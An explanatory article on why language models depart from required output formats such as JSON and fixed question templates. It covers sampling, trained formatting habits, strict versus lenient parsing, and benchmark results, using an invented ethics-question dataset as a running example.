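# Why language models depart from required output formats, and what the departures do to generated datasets and pipelines

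## What a format deviation is

A format deviation is any departure of a language model's output from the required form, whether or not its content is right. A large language model is a program that continues a given passage of text. Much software now includes such models, trained to answer questions, extract facts from documents and write material to order. A person can read an answer in almost any layout, but a program that processes the answer looks for a certain field in a certain place. If the field is missing, the program stops or, worse, stores something wrong. Developers therefore request output in a fixed form, most often JSON, a plain-text notation that pairs field names with values inside curly braces.

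An invented case will serve as the running example. A researcher needs 1,200 questions about everyday ethics, 300 in each of four categories: honesty, privacy, property and safety. Every question has to follow a prompt template, a fixed text with slots for the model to fill: "Is it acceptable to [action] when [circumstance]?" The researcher's program requests 20 questions at a time, all in one category, which comes to 60 requests. It expects each question as a JSON record like this one:

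```
{"category": "privacy", "question": "Is it acceptable to read a diary when its owner has died?"}
```

### Why an instruction does not settle the form

A model writes in tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token from that distribution and adds it to the text, and the process repeats on the longer text. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), a Google guide for developers, gives an example in which a model labels a lukewarm comment about a restaurant. The token "Neutral" has a log probability of −0.0214, "Positive" −4.8219 and "Negative" −5.6293. Raising *e* to those numbers gives probabilities of 97.9%, 0.8% and 0.4%, so about one draw in fifty produces a token other than "Neutral".

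An instruction in the prompt works through the same calculation, because the prompt is part of the text from which the model computes the next distribution. In Dong's example of a sentence built word by word, the most likely words after "The" are generic, while those after "The best thing about living in Toronto is the" include "diversity" and "food". Similarly, "return only JSON" makes an opening brace or bracket much more likely as the first token and makes "Here" or "Sure" much less likely, but still possible. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains that an unconstrained model can select any token at any step, including a curly brace where JSON doesn't allow one.

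Training makes format-breaking tokens less likely, but the model can still produce them. In 2024 OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4o on complicated schemas, which are machine-readable descriptions of the fields, types and permitted values that an output must have. The model matched the schema 93% of the time on the company's own benchmark. It reached 100% only when OpenAI added constrained decoding, which blocks format-breaking tokens at each step. The gap can be far wider for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *The Format Tax* (2026) reports valid output 55.7% of the time without constrained decoding and 92.2% with it.

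Some format deviations happen by chance. A vocabulary of 200,000 tokens includes many very unlikely ones, as Together AI's *Inference parameters and sampling* describes, and random sampling occasionally picks one. Developers can exclude the unlikely tokens or lower the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, though Google Cloud's *Adjust parameter values* says outputs may still vary slightly between runs.

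Lowering the temperature does not prevent a deviation that is itself the most probable continuation. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, ran nine OpenAI and Anthropic models through a question-answering pipeline that stated the required form only in the prompt. The prompt prohibited Markdown code fences, the lines of three backticks that set off code. At temperature 0, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 put a fence around all 475 of its first attempts.

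Small chances of a slip also add up over a long or complicated output. Oliveira (2026) gives an example in *Less Is More*, an account of building a word game on small models that run on a phone: if each field is right 85% of the time, a record with two fields is entirely right 72% of the time and a record with seven only 32%. By the same reasoning, if each ethics question has a 0.5% chance of a slip, a list of 20 has a 9.5% chance of containing at least one. The formula assumes that slips are independent, but they can be far from it, as Haiku's 475 fences out of 475 show. It therefore explains roughly why length and complexity hurt, but predicts particular pass rates poorly.

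### The kinds of deviation

Before a model's output enters the dataset, a parser usually turns the text into data and a validator compares the data with a schema. For each common kind of deviation in the ethics example, the table shows an invented output and the first check that would reject it. To save space, the table shows only one record from each list of 20, except in the row on the number of items.

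| Deviation | Invented output | First check to reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Text around the record | `Here is your question: {"category": "privacy", "question": "Is it acceptable to…"}` | Parser |
| Markdown fence | `` ```json {"category": "privacy", "question": "Is it acceptable to…"} ``` `` | Parser |
| Cut-off ending | `{"category": "privacy", "question": "Is it acceptable to read a di` | Parser |
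| Renamed field | `{"topic": "privacy", "question": "Is it acceptable to…"}` | Validator, if the schema makes `category` compulsory |
| Missing field | `{"question": "Is it acceptable to…"}` | Validator, on the same condition |
| Category off the list | `{"category": "confidentiality", "question": "Is it acceptable to…"}` | Validator, if the schema lists the four permitted values |
| Reworded template | `{"category": "privacy", "question": "Would it be wrong to read a dead person's diary?"}` | None, unless the schema includes a pattern for the wording |
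| Wrong number of items | 18 well-formed records in reply to a request for 20 | None, unless something counts them |

Deviations that make the parser reject the output are easy to notice. They include code fences, extra text around the data and syntax errors. *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction* (2025), which had small models pull data from clinical notes, lists blood pressures such as 128/68 without quotation marks, missing commas between fields and unescaped characters inside strings. A cut-off ending usually means that the model reached a limit on output length. According to OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, the response from the API, the interface through which programs call OpenAI's models, then gives length as the reason for stopping, so a program can detect the problem. The model may also refuse and return an explanation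 instead of the record. Any of these deviations can remove many questions from the ethics dataset. If the parser accepts only clean JSON, one stray sentence before a list of 20 questions causes all 20 to be lost.

Models sometimes rename fields. In Oliveira's game, the prompt specified a field called "word", but the model sometimes returned "palabra", apparently because it applied the instruction about output language to field names too. In Verma's tests, 72.5% of GPT-4o's failures were cases where it returned the schema definition instead of a record. Across all 1,126 failures in those tests, code fences accounted for 60.5%, text over a length limit for 23.4% and values outside the allowed list for 0.7%. Haiku 4.5 produced 878 of these failures, so the ranking mostly reflects that model's errors.

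How much the validator catches depends on how the developer wrote the schema. If the schema describes `category` only as text, "confidentiality" passes, and the dataset gains an unrequested fifth category. If `category` is optional, a record that calls it "topic" also passes, with the category left blank. Defaults can be permissive too. Verma used Pydantic, a widely used Python library for checking data, in its standard mode, which ignores extra fields and converts values of the wrong type where it can. OpenAI's version of JSON Schema lets developers set stricter rules. They can require fields, list permitted values, set a minimum number of items, ban unlisted fields, and specify patterns that a string must match. A pattern for the ethics template might be `^Is it acceptable to .+ when .+\?$`. It would reject the question in the table but accept nonsense that fits the template, such as "Is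 it acceptable to banana when Tuesday?"

A deviation that passes the parser and reaches later stages unnoticed is a silent failure. Rewording is the most likely source of silent failures in a templated dataset, partly because it can be slight or substantial. "Is it acceptable to read a diary once its owner has died?" differs from the template by one word. The version in the table asks whether the act is wrong instead of acceptable, which reverses the meaning of "yes". Wang, Zhou and Ding (2026) make a similar point in *FMBench* about Markdown documents, where an output can be well formed but inconsistent between sections, and where errors of a few tokens do disproportionate harm. Short lists go unnoticed for a different reason, because every record in them is fine. If they are more common in one category than in the others, the categories' shares of the dataset shift.

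### Three tests

Each ethics record must pass three tests, in order: it must parse, fit the schema, and have the right content. OpenAI promises only valid JSON for its older JSON mode, and also promises a match to the schema for its Structured Outputs feature. It doesn't promise the right content for either. A record with the category "privacy" and the question "Is it acceptable to keep a wallet when nobody saw you find it?" passes the first two tests but fails the third, because the question belongs under property.

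A model can pass the second test far more often than the third. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema, and scored the answers field by field against a checked reference. On 5,000 text records, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed the first two tests 99.97% of the time but got every field right in 48.6% of its responses. The scoring is strict, since "United States" counts as an error where the reference has "American", and 82.5% of GPT-5.4's individual values did match. But some errors were real. In a separate set of meeting transcripts, one model gave the target age for a product as 25 to 35 when the reference had 15 to 35, which no schema would catch. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) proposes that operators track such cases separately, as a "wrong-valid-schema rate", because a dashboard that shows only schema validity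 will miss them.

Failing an early test also hides the results of later ones. When Verma removed the code fences from 681 outputs that had failed to parse and validated the contents, only 48.0% passed. The other 354 had a second fault, nearly always text over a length limit, but the original error messages had shown only the parsing problem.

### Strict parsing, lenient parsing and the pass rate

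Strict parsing accepts an output only if it fits the required form exactly. Lenient parsing first strips or corrects harmless departures, for example by removing a fence or taking the first complete record out of a longer reply. What counts as harmless is a judgement about the task. Oliveira's parser eventually ignored field names and assigned values by type, treating a list as the hints and a short string as the word. That works because the game's fields look different. In the ethics records both fields are text, so assigning values by type would be much riskier.

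The choice between strict and lenient parsing can change the measured results substantially. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) had a model return true-or-false labels as JSON, and a strict parser rejected 58.3% of 6,175 outputs. Of the rejected outputs, 96.8% held a valid label inside a longer reply, typically followed by a paragraph of reasoning. A parser that extracted the label cut the failures to 1.9%, and measured accuracy rose from 85.68% to 90.17%. But on true claims where the correct label stayed the same, accuracy fell from 79.05% to 71.50%, because the model was wrong more often in its longer replies, which strict parsing had happened to discard.

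A small case from *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) is closer to the ethics dataset. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, proposed destinations for 20 invented personas. The first parser looked only for bracketed JSON and read 3 of the 20 replies. The others put the data in Markdown or prose, or were cut off at a 1,024-token limit. A less strict parser read all 20 and raised the number of distinct destinations from 27 to 131. Twenty replies are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the choice of parser clearly determined much of what the dataset contained.

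The pass rate is the share of outputs that the parser and validator accept, so it depends on the checking code as much as on the model. Of the 2,896 first attempts in Verma's study, 75.7% passed strictly, and 85.8% would have passed if the program had removed fences first. Loosening the schema also raises the pass rate. When Verma raised the limits on text length, the failure rate for the same 178 outputs from Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 15.7% to 5.6%.

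The rate also depends on what it counts. In Verma's pipeline, 28.2% of all attempts failed, yet 948 of 973 runs finished because the program retried each failure up to three times. For the ethics dataset, the rate could count requests, records or finished questions, and a batch of 18 good records can score perfectly by records but fall short by finished questions. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports the parse rate and schema validity in separate columns, and gives the share of outputs it excluded from later measurements alongside those measurements.

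## How often models break a required format

Published rates of format failure range from 0% to 100%. The strongest models of 2026 rarely get a simple format wrong, while some small models paired with a strict parser fail on every reply. Much of this variation comes from differences between the tests, so a rate means little without details of the model, prompt, schema and parser. Nobody appears to have directly measured how often models keep to a fixed question template, so the evidence for that is indirect.

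### Benchmarks of structure

*StructEval* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 2,035 examples covering 18 output formats and 44 types of task, such as writing JSON from a description, converting one format into another, or writing code that draws a diagram. The abstract presents OpenAI's o1-mini as the state of the art, with an average score of 75.58 out of 100, though GPT-4o scored 76.02 in the full results.

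These scores give partial credit, so they are not pass rates. For text formats, 20% of the score depends on whether the output parses and 80% on whether it contains the required fields, so valid JSON with half its fields missing still scores 60 out of 100. For visual formats, 70% of the score depends on whether another model finds the expected content in the picture. o1-mini and GPT-4o also date from 2024, several model generations ago. Even then, most models scored above 90% when they generated common formats such as JSON, CSV and YAML. Rarer formats were harder, and open-weight models averaged 8.58% on TOML, a configuration file format.

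Liquid AI's *IFStruct*, published in June 2026, tests only the structure of replies. Each prompt asks for a few invented items, such as three poetry anthologies, and states the fields, types, permitted values and number of items. Half of the prompts state these requirements in casual prose, sometimes revising them partway through. Many ask for text that is awkward to store in JSON, such as poems with line breaks and quotation marks. A reply passes only if it meets every structural requirement. JSONSchemaBench uses about 10,000 real schemas, mainly to compare constrained-decoding software.

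Liquid AI set the difficulty so that frontier models can come near 100%, but its results table covers only open-weight models. It also gives their scores on the text formats in StructEval and on the text part of the Structured Output Benchmark (SOB) by Singh and colleagues:

| Model | IFStruct | StructEval, text formats | SOB, text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.9 | 80.2 | 85.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.0 | 79.2 | 85.3 |
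| Qwen3-8B | 79.8 | 78.1 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 36.3 | 72.8 | 81.0 |
| LFM2.5-350M | 21.1 | 43.8 | 56.1 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.5 | 31.3 | 20.5 |

Qwen3.5-4B looks weak on IFStruct and respectable on the other two, partly because those two give credit for partly correct replies. Training can also improve this skill. The score of LFM2.5-350M, one of Liquid AI's own models, rose from 21.1% to 44.9% after the company trained it on similar prompts.

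Of these benchmarks, IFStruct is closest to the ethics dataset because it requires the model to invent a set number of items. But its validator does not check text against patterns, so it would not detect a reworded template.

### The gap between form and content

Interfaze, the company behind SOB, has extended the benchmark's leaderboard from 21 models to 28, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The schema and value scores below are averages over text, scanned documents and meeting transcripts, with more weight on harder schemas. The last column is the value score divided by the schema score, which gives the share of correct values within the replies that fit the schema.

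| Model | Replies that fit the schema | Correct values | Gap, in points | Correct values within replies that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.3% | 79.8% | 19.5 | 80.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99.3% | 78.7% | 20.6 | 79.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.8% | 79.5% | 18.3 | 81.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 82.0% | 14.6 | 84.9% |
| Schematron-8B | 98.7% | 73.1% | 25.6 | 74.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 84.5% | 66.7% | 17.8 | 78.9% |

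Interfaze sets the values score to zero whenever a reply fails the schema, so the gap comes entirely from well-formed replies with wrong or missing values. Some of these are real mistakes, since the text questions often require the model to combine facts from two passages, and the transcripts are long and full of overlapping speakers. Others come from the strict scoring, which marks a list as wrong if its items are right but in a different order.

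The last column also shows that GPT-OSS-20B is about as accurate as GPT-5.4 when its reply fits the schema, so most of the gap between them comes from format failures. Singh and colleagues could not parse 659 of GPT-OSS-20B's 5,000 replies on the text records. Schematron-8B, by contrast, almost always returns the right structure but makes more errors in the content.

All of these models are at least a generation behind the newest ones. Interfaze also turned off reasoning wherever it could, and its ranking includes one of its own models, in tenth place.

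### Right answers in unusable form

*When Correct Isn't Usable* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,319 arithmetic word problems from GSM8K and 5,000 harder mathematics problems from MATH. An answer counted as usable only if it was mathematically right and sat inside a valid JSON record with one field for the reasoning and one for the answer.

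With no system prompt, the models solved 77% to 85% of the GSM8K problems, but none of their answers were usable. The prompt in that condition did not ask for JSON, so a second condition is more informative. It added a short system prompt, like one a developer might write before seeing any output, that asked for a JSON object with the two named fields. The table shows the share of usable answers on GSM8K under this prompt, under constrained decoding alone, and after prompt optimisation with AloLab, the team's own method. It includes GPT-4o to check whether larger models have the same problem.

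| Model | Short JSON prompt | Constrained decoding | AloLab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.4% | 52.5% | 84.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 15.3% | 87.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.3% | 32.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | Not tested | 95.2% |

AloLab rewrites a model's system prompt in response to the model's errors. It runs the model on 150 GSM8K problems or 350 MATH problems, and code checks each reply for valid JSON and a correct answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then reads the replies, lists the recurring faults and rewrites the prompt. After three rewrites, AloLab keeps the version that did best on a separate set of problems. Galeone and colleagues repeated the procedure five times for each model and averaged the results.

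Gemma and GPT-4o scored zero under the short prompt because they put every record inside a Markdown fence. For Gemma, a single rewrite prohibiting fences raised the share of usable answers from 0% to about 80% on the validation problems. On MATH, the short prompt suggested LaTeX, whose backslashes broke Llama's JSON. AloLab's rewrite asked for plain text such as "3/4" instead, and valid JSON rose from 47.4% to 77.9%. Across the three small models, AloLab reached 34% to 40% usable answers on MATH, compared with 0% to 8.5% for the short prompt.

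A lenient parser would have achieved much of this with less effort. With answers recovered from the fenced replies, Gemma was right on 88.4% of GSM8K problems and GPT-4o on 95.7%, both slightly higher than with AloLab. On MATH, AloLab did better than lenient parsing for Gemma (40.2% against 32.0%) but worse for Qwen (34.3% against 47.5%). AloLab also needs a strong model to do the rewriting. With Claude 3 Haiku in that role, Llama's average on GSM8K fell from 84.2% to 61.0%, and three of the five runs ended below 50%.

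### Results for 2026 models

*BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) tested nine models on questions about laboratory procedures, with 1,490 attempts each. Claude Opus 5 and the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, never misformatted an answer. Grok 4.5 did so in 0.7% of attempts, Kimi K3 in 4.2% and GLM 5.2 in 12.1%. Gemini 3.6 Flash had no format errors but refused 7.1% of the requests. A model with no format errors in 1,490 attempts could still have a true error rate of up to about 0.2%, by the usual rule of dividing three by the number of attempts. If these rates carried over to the ethics dataset, GLM 5.2 would spoil about 7 of the 60 requests, or 145 questions, while the GPT-5.6 models would probably spoil none.

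Even strong models sometimes fail to meet stricter format requirements. With Verma's schemas, which included patterns for identifiers and limits on text length, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 3.5% of attempts, Claude Opus 4.8 4.9%, Claude Sonnet 5 21.4% and Claude Haiku 4.5 66.1%. Failure rates also varied by subject. Opus 4.8 failed 1.2% of attempts on general-knowledge questions and 10.9% on questions about financial documents.

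The evidence for the newest models is less direct. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 136 families of easy prompts, each containing four closely related versions. Thirteen families test strict formatting rules or instructions about what to avoid, but they belong to a group of 40 that also covers arithmetic, sorting and symbol manipulation. The researchers estimated how often a model would get a whole family right, with four attempts at each version. For this group, the estimates were 98.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 97.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 83.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 75.2% for Claude Opus 5.5.

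These figures measure consistency better than they measure typical failure rates, because the researchers kept only prompts that at least one earlier model had failed. The figures also depend heavily on settings. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 97.5% with high reasoning effort and 55.1% with low.

### Why the rates differ so much

The choice of parser alone can move a failure rate from one extreme to the other, as it did for Gemma's fenced answers. In Verma's data, a parser that removed fences would have cut Sonnet 5's failure rate from 21.4% to 9.6% and Haiku 4.5's from 66.1% to 44.2%.

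Models also break the format more often when schemas are harder and inputs are longer. GPT-5.4's output almost always fitted the schema on SOB's text records, but on only 86.9% of the meeting transcripts. The transcripts average about 7,400 tokens, compared with about 900 for the text records, and 98% of their schemas are in the hardest class, compared with 61% for the text records.

Small models generally break required formats more often, especially when compressed to run on modest hardware. In *Lot Machine* (2026), a study of data extraction from auction catalogues, compressed local models produced no valid JSON from a prompt alone, while larger models did reasonably well. But larger models aren't always more reliable. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (2026) measured how often models acting as judges began their reply with the verdict, as instructed. Qwen3 did so 66.3% of the time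 with 1.7 billion parameters, 88.5% with 4 billion and 50.6% with 8 billion.

Results with and without constrained decoding don't belong in the same comparison, although constraints don't always eliminate failures in practice. When Singh and colleagues had the model providers enforce the schema, Gemini 2.5 Flash's pass rate on the meeting transcripts rose from 86.0% to 95.6%, but GPT-5.4's fell from 86.9% to 80.8%. The test used only 115 transcripts, so a few records account for that fall.

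A developer can't safely rely on a rate measured in another study. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 50.6% to 100% when only the benchmark changed, and from 50.6% to 67.6% when only the two verdict words changed. A trial run with the real prompt, schema and parser would be more informative, but it has to be fairly large. Sixty requests without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 5%, and it takes about 300 without a failure to rule out rates above 1%.

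### Fixed question templates

Most of these tests cover fields, types and syntax. A question template also fixes the wording inside a field, which few studies check. *A Prompt Pattern Catalog to Enhance Prompt Engineering with ChatGPT* (2023) recommends templates with placeholders and reports that models typically follow them, but that extra text around the template is harder to prevent. These observations come from practical experience, without counts, and concern models that are now very old.

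*Adaptive Ecological Momentary Assessment with a Hybrid Language Model* (2026) provides the nearest measurement. It compares ten systems that generate questions for short surveys that people answer during daily life. All ten usually returned output that a program could parse, but the share of replies that followed a fixed set of rules on wording and structure ranged from 0% for Gemma 3 4B to 100% for Qwen3.5 4B and for a model that the researchers had adapted to the task. Only four systems reproduced an exact wrapper around a forecast every time.

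*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) tested the simpler skill of including given keywords. Seven models, among them Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B, included them 88% to 99% of the time. They were less reliable at avoiding given keywords, succeeding 75% to nearly 100% of the time. A template is stricter than a keyword list because its fixed words must appear in order, but it is also the same in every request. These figures are therefore only a loose guide to how often a model would keep a template such as "Is it acceptable to [action] when [circumstance]?" intact.

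Measuring the departures directly would take little work. *Small, Private Language Models as Teammates for Educational Assessment Design* (2026) already scores generated exam questions by whether they follow a set list of verbs. A pattern for the whole template would check the ethics questions in the same way, and counting the matches separately for honesty, privacy, property and safety would show whether the rewording is concentrated in one category.

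## Trained habits that compete with the template

Many format deviations are the outputs that a model's training made most likely. Developers usually build a chat model by pretraining a base model to continue text of all kinds, then post-training it to answer people helpfully. In post-training, they train the model on example answers, then use reinforcement learning to raise the probability of answers that score well. The score often comes from a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers.

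Those choices affect layout as well as content. According to *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), the people who rate answers tend to be technical and educated and to favour clearly structured text, so training on their ratings selects for headings, lists and bold type. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), after Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was trained with a reward model built on English preference data, its use of every Markdown feature counted in the study rose substantially. The habits differ between models. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) found headings, nested lists and bold type throughout ChatGPT's answers, while Claude kept to basic lists.

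Post-training changes relatively few word choices. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) introduced a way to find them by giving the base model a chat model's answer up to each position and checking how highly it ranks the chat model's next token. *Nudging* (2024) used this comparison on three pairs of models and found that the disagreements cluster where the base model is unsure. The base model's top choice had a probability below 50% at only 11% of positions, but those positions included over 80% of the ones post-training had changed. A trained habit therefore has most influence where several continuations are plausible.

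### One question, word by word

In the ethics dataset, the first such point is the reply's first token. The program needs an opening bracket or brace there, but a model trained on chat tends to start with a code fence or "Here are 20 questions". Within each question, the fixed words of the template compete with more natural ones. The probabilities in this table are invented, but the pattern is plausible.

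| Required text | Likely rivals | Probability of the required text |
|---|---|---|
| Is | Would, Should, Can | 99% |
| it | "reading", as in "Is reading a diary…" | 99.5% |
| acceptable | okay, wrong, ever | 98% |
| to | "for", as in "for a nurse to…" | 98% |
| [action] | None, since the text is free | – |
| when | if, after, without, a question mark | 90% |
| [circumstance] | None, since the text is free | – |
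| ? | A comma, "or" | 99% |

Multiplying the probabilities gives an 84% chance that a question follows the template throughout, so about 190 of the 1,200 questions would depart from it. The departure is most likely at "when". The opening words form a stock phrase, so each one makes the next more likely, but "when" follows text that the model has just made up, and many words could grammatically come next. If the action already contains the circumstance, as in "read a dead relative's diary", the question is complete and a question mark naturally follows. Raising the probability of "when" to 99% would cut the share of deviating questions from 16% to 7%.

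The template also suits some categories better than others. Safety questions fit "when" easily, as in "Is it acceptable to drive when you are tired?" Honesty questions often include a purpose, as in "lie to spare a friend's feelings", and property questions often include a description, as in "keep a wallet that you found". If the model follows the more natural wording, the deviations will be concentrated in the honesty and property categories.

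### Inverse IFEval

*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models follow instructions that conflict with their training. It reverses conventions common in the example answers used for post-training, such as clear layout and correct facts. Experts wrote seed questions, language models generated more from them, and experts reviewed the results. The benchmark has 1,012 items of eight types, half in English and half in Chinese.

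| Type | What the model has to do | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Question Correction | Notice that none of the offered answers is right | 90 |
| Intentional Textual Flaws | Include a set number of typing errors | 86 |
| Code without Comments | Write working code with no comments | 198 |
| Counter-Conventional Formatting | Avoid the usual layout, such as lists and paragraphs | 82 |
| Deliberately Incorrect Answers | Get a set number of easy questions wrong | 186 |
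| Instructional Induction | Answer a changed question about a familiar puzzle | 154 |
| Mid-turn Instruction Modification | Obey only the last of several instructions | 108 |
| Counterfactual Answering | Answer from a text that contradicts the facts | 108 |

The formatting items are closest to the template problem. One is a request for ten pieces of advice on building a good physique, written without separate paragraphs, numbers or bullets. The next table gives English scores for some of the models, all from 2025.

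| Model | Overall | Counter-Conventional Formatting | Code without Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-high | 75.66 | 68.35 | 82.93 |
| GPT-5-high | 73.72 | 72.73 | 83.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.55 | 56.57 | 75.61 |
| Claude 4 Opus, thinking | 67.16 | 47.47 | 80.08 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 54.22 | 57.91 | 79.67 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.33 | 44.78 | 82.93 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 40.28 | 21.72 | 85.37 |

Qwen3-235B-Instruct ranked near the bottom on Inverse IFEval but fifth on IFEval, an older benchmark of 541 prompts with ordinary rules that a program can check. Its results also varied widely with the habit being tested. It left comments out of code more reliably than GPT-5 did, but failed nearly four in five of the formatting items.

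Language models did the scoring. Zhang and colleagues compared the scores of several candidate judges with scores that human experts had verified, and chose the most accurate judge for each type. OpenAI's o4-mini-high, which was also one of the models under test, judged the formatting items with 98.57% accuracy. That figure is probably slightly too high, because the team picked judges by their results on this comparison, but an error rate of a few per cent cannot explain a gap of 51 points between GPT-5-high and Qwen3-235B-Instruct. A bigger limitation is that each language has only 41 formatting items, so differences of a few points mean little.

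Zhang and colleagues also drew 32 answers to each prompt from five models and kept the best. Four of the five then scored close to 90 or above, averaged over both languages. The models could follow most of these instructions, but answers that did so were often too improbable to appear in a single draw.

### Measuring a model's own habits

Inverse IFEval assumes that all models share the same conventions. *ReFormBench* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark, checked each model's defaults by first having ten models answer 910 questions without any formatting rules. A rule counted as opposing a model's default if it banned something the model had done or required something it had not done. When Qwen3.6-27B received the rules one at a time, it satisfied 86.8% of those that opposed its default and 91.3% of those that matched it.

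Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, found a similar gap for coding agents, which edit files and run commands as well as write text. They labelled rules as opposing the usual default, based partly on how nine models behaved on tasks with the rule withheld and partly on their own judgement. They applied the same labels to every model instead of setting a separate baseline for each. All 12 models scored 3.6 to 7.4 points lower on these rules than on the full set.

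These gaps are much smaller than the spread of scores on Inverse IFEval, whose items are extreme by design. Qwen3.6-27B also failed nearly 9% of the rules that matched its default, so habit is only one cause of deviation. But a small disadvantage adds up when a rule has to hold every time, as a template does over 60 requests. In ReFormBench, a rule against a model's default appeared in about four prompts on average, and Kimi K3, the best model, followed such a rule in all of its prompts only 80.2% of the time.

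Language models scored most of the results in both benchmarks. The two judges in ReFormBench agreed on 87.67% of verdicts, and the researchers settled a sample of the disagreements by hand. A fixed question template doesn't need a model as judge, because its wording can be checked by pattern matching.

### Whether thinking helps

Thinking models, which write out reasoning before they answer, did better on Inverse IFEval than ordinary models. On the English formatting items, Qwen3-30B scored 31.31 in its thinking version and 15.99 in its ordinary one, and the gap was even larger for Qwen3-235B. Zhang and colleagues suggest that thinking lets the model interpret an unusual rule, plan the layout and check a draft. They take these explanations mostly from earlier research and did not test them separately.

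*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) reports more mixed results on IFEval. The study ran five Qwen3 models with thinking on and off, keeping the weights and prompts the same. With thinking on, the share of prompts with every rule satisfied fell by 0.55 to 3.52 percentage points, but between 10% and 20% of prompts changed from pass to fail or the reverse. Compliance improved by 5.3 points on rules about counting and overall structure, and fell by 8.5 points on rules about exact wording or punctuation, such as copying the prompt, ending with a set phrase or using no commas.

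Longer answers explain much of that loss, which shrank to about 2 points among answers of similar length. Senthil Kumar sorted the rules into these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, but four Hunyuan models then showed the same split.

Thinking may help less with a question template than Inverse IFEval suggests, because the template must be copied exactly. Thinking could help a model count 20 questions but also lead it to change a word in one of them. It neither helped nor hurt JSON output consistently across the Qwen3 models.

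### What a better prompt changes

A prompt cannot remove a habit, but it can make the required words more likely at the points where the habit competes. For the ethics dataset, a more exact prompt might read:

```
Write 20 questions about privacy. Each must have exactly this form:
Is it acceptable to [action] when [circumstance]?
Copy the words outside the brackets unchanged.
[action]: a verb phrase such as "read a diary", without the circumstance.
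[circumstance]: a clause with its own subject and verb, such as "its owner has died".
Example: Is it acceptable to read a diary when its owner has died?
```

The third line separates the fixed text from the free text. The description of the action slot targets the weak point at "when", because the model is less likely to end a question early if it hasn't yet given a circumstance. The worked example gives the model a pattern to continue, in which "when" follows an action. Examples may also influence the content, and a single example about a diary could produce a dataset full of diaries. Several examples on unrelated subjects would reduce that risk.

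*STaR-DRO* (2026) describes a similar approach for labelling messages. Its prompt defines the output as a contract, a JSON array in which every entry has exactly three fields, one of them copied word for word from the message. According to the paper, the contract reduces drift over a long list by turning open-ended writing into filling in a fixed structure.

Gao and colleagues tested a more general addition, a checklist appended to each of 5,000 prompts for Qwen3.5-9B. It told the model to identify every rule, plan a minimal layout, avoid anything unrequested and check the answer before giving it. The share of replies that satisfied all three rules in the prompt rose from 52.76% to 65.20%.

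Small changes in wording also affect how reliably models follow instructions. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) measured how often models succeed on every version of a request. The strongest open-weight model scored 92.1% on the original IFEval prompts and 88.9% across four phrasings of each, while the weakest dropped from 58.0% to 41.4%. Developers should therefore test a few phrasings on the model they plan to use, especially if it is small.

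The template is often easier to change than the model. If a trial shows that the model keeps writing "if" for "when", the researcher could adopt "if". The researcher could also request only the action and the circumstance, as separate fields, and let the program add the fixed words. The model then can't reword the template, and a missing circumstance becomes an empty field that a validator can catch. Some of the assembled sentences may still be ungrammatical, for example if the model supplies "reading a diary" as the action.

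### Disobedience and vague requests

Some apparent failures come from ambiguous requests. In one Inverse IFEval prompt, the user wants a travel plan that is not "in a list or segmented form". Claude 4 Opus wrote ordinary paragraphs, and the benchmark counted this as a failure because "segmented" was meant to rule out paragraph breaks. A person could easily have read it as a ban on separate numbered steps. An earlier version of the paper, *Inverse IFEval* (2025), includes a case that is harder to classify. The prompt banned "bullet point format", and GPT-OSS-120B replied with a numbered list, which arguably obeys the words of the ban but clearly not its purpose.

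The ethics template, as first written, has similar gaps. It does not specify whether the circumstance can be a single word such as "alone", or whether "Is it ever acceptable to" counts as a match. If the researcher's pattern rejects something the prompt left open, the pass rate partly reflects the prompt's ambiguity.

Stating the missing rule and rerunning the request helps separate the two causes. Most of Gemma's failures disappeared once Galeone and colleagues' revised prompt prohibited code fences, so the missing rule had caused them. In Verma's tests, the prompt already prohibited code fences, so Claude Haiku 4.5's use of them was a failure to follow an instruction.

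A third possible cause is that the model can't do the task. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) controls for this by counting only the examples that a model gets right under an ordinary instruction. Its failure rate is the share of those examples on which the model still gives the ordinary answer when instructed to do something else. For the ethics dataset, the researcher can similarly start by requesting privacy questions with no template. If the questions are sensible, the model can do the underlying task, and their usual wording shows which habits will compete with the template.

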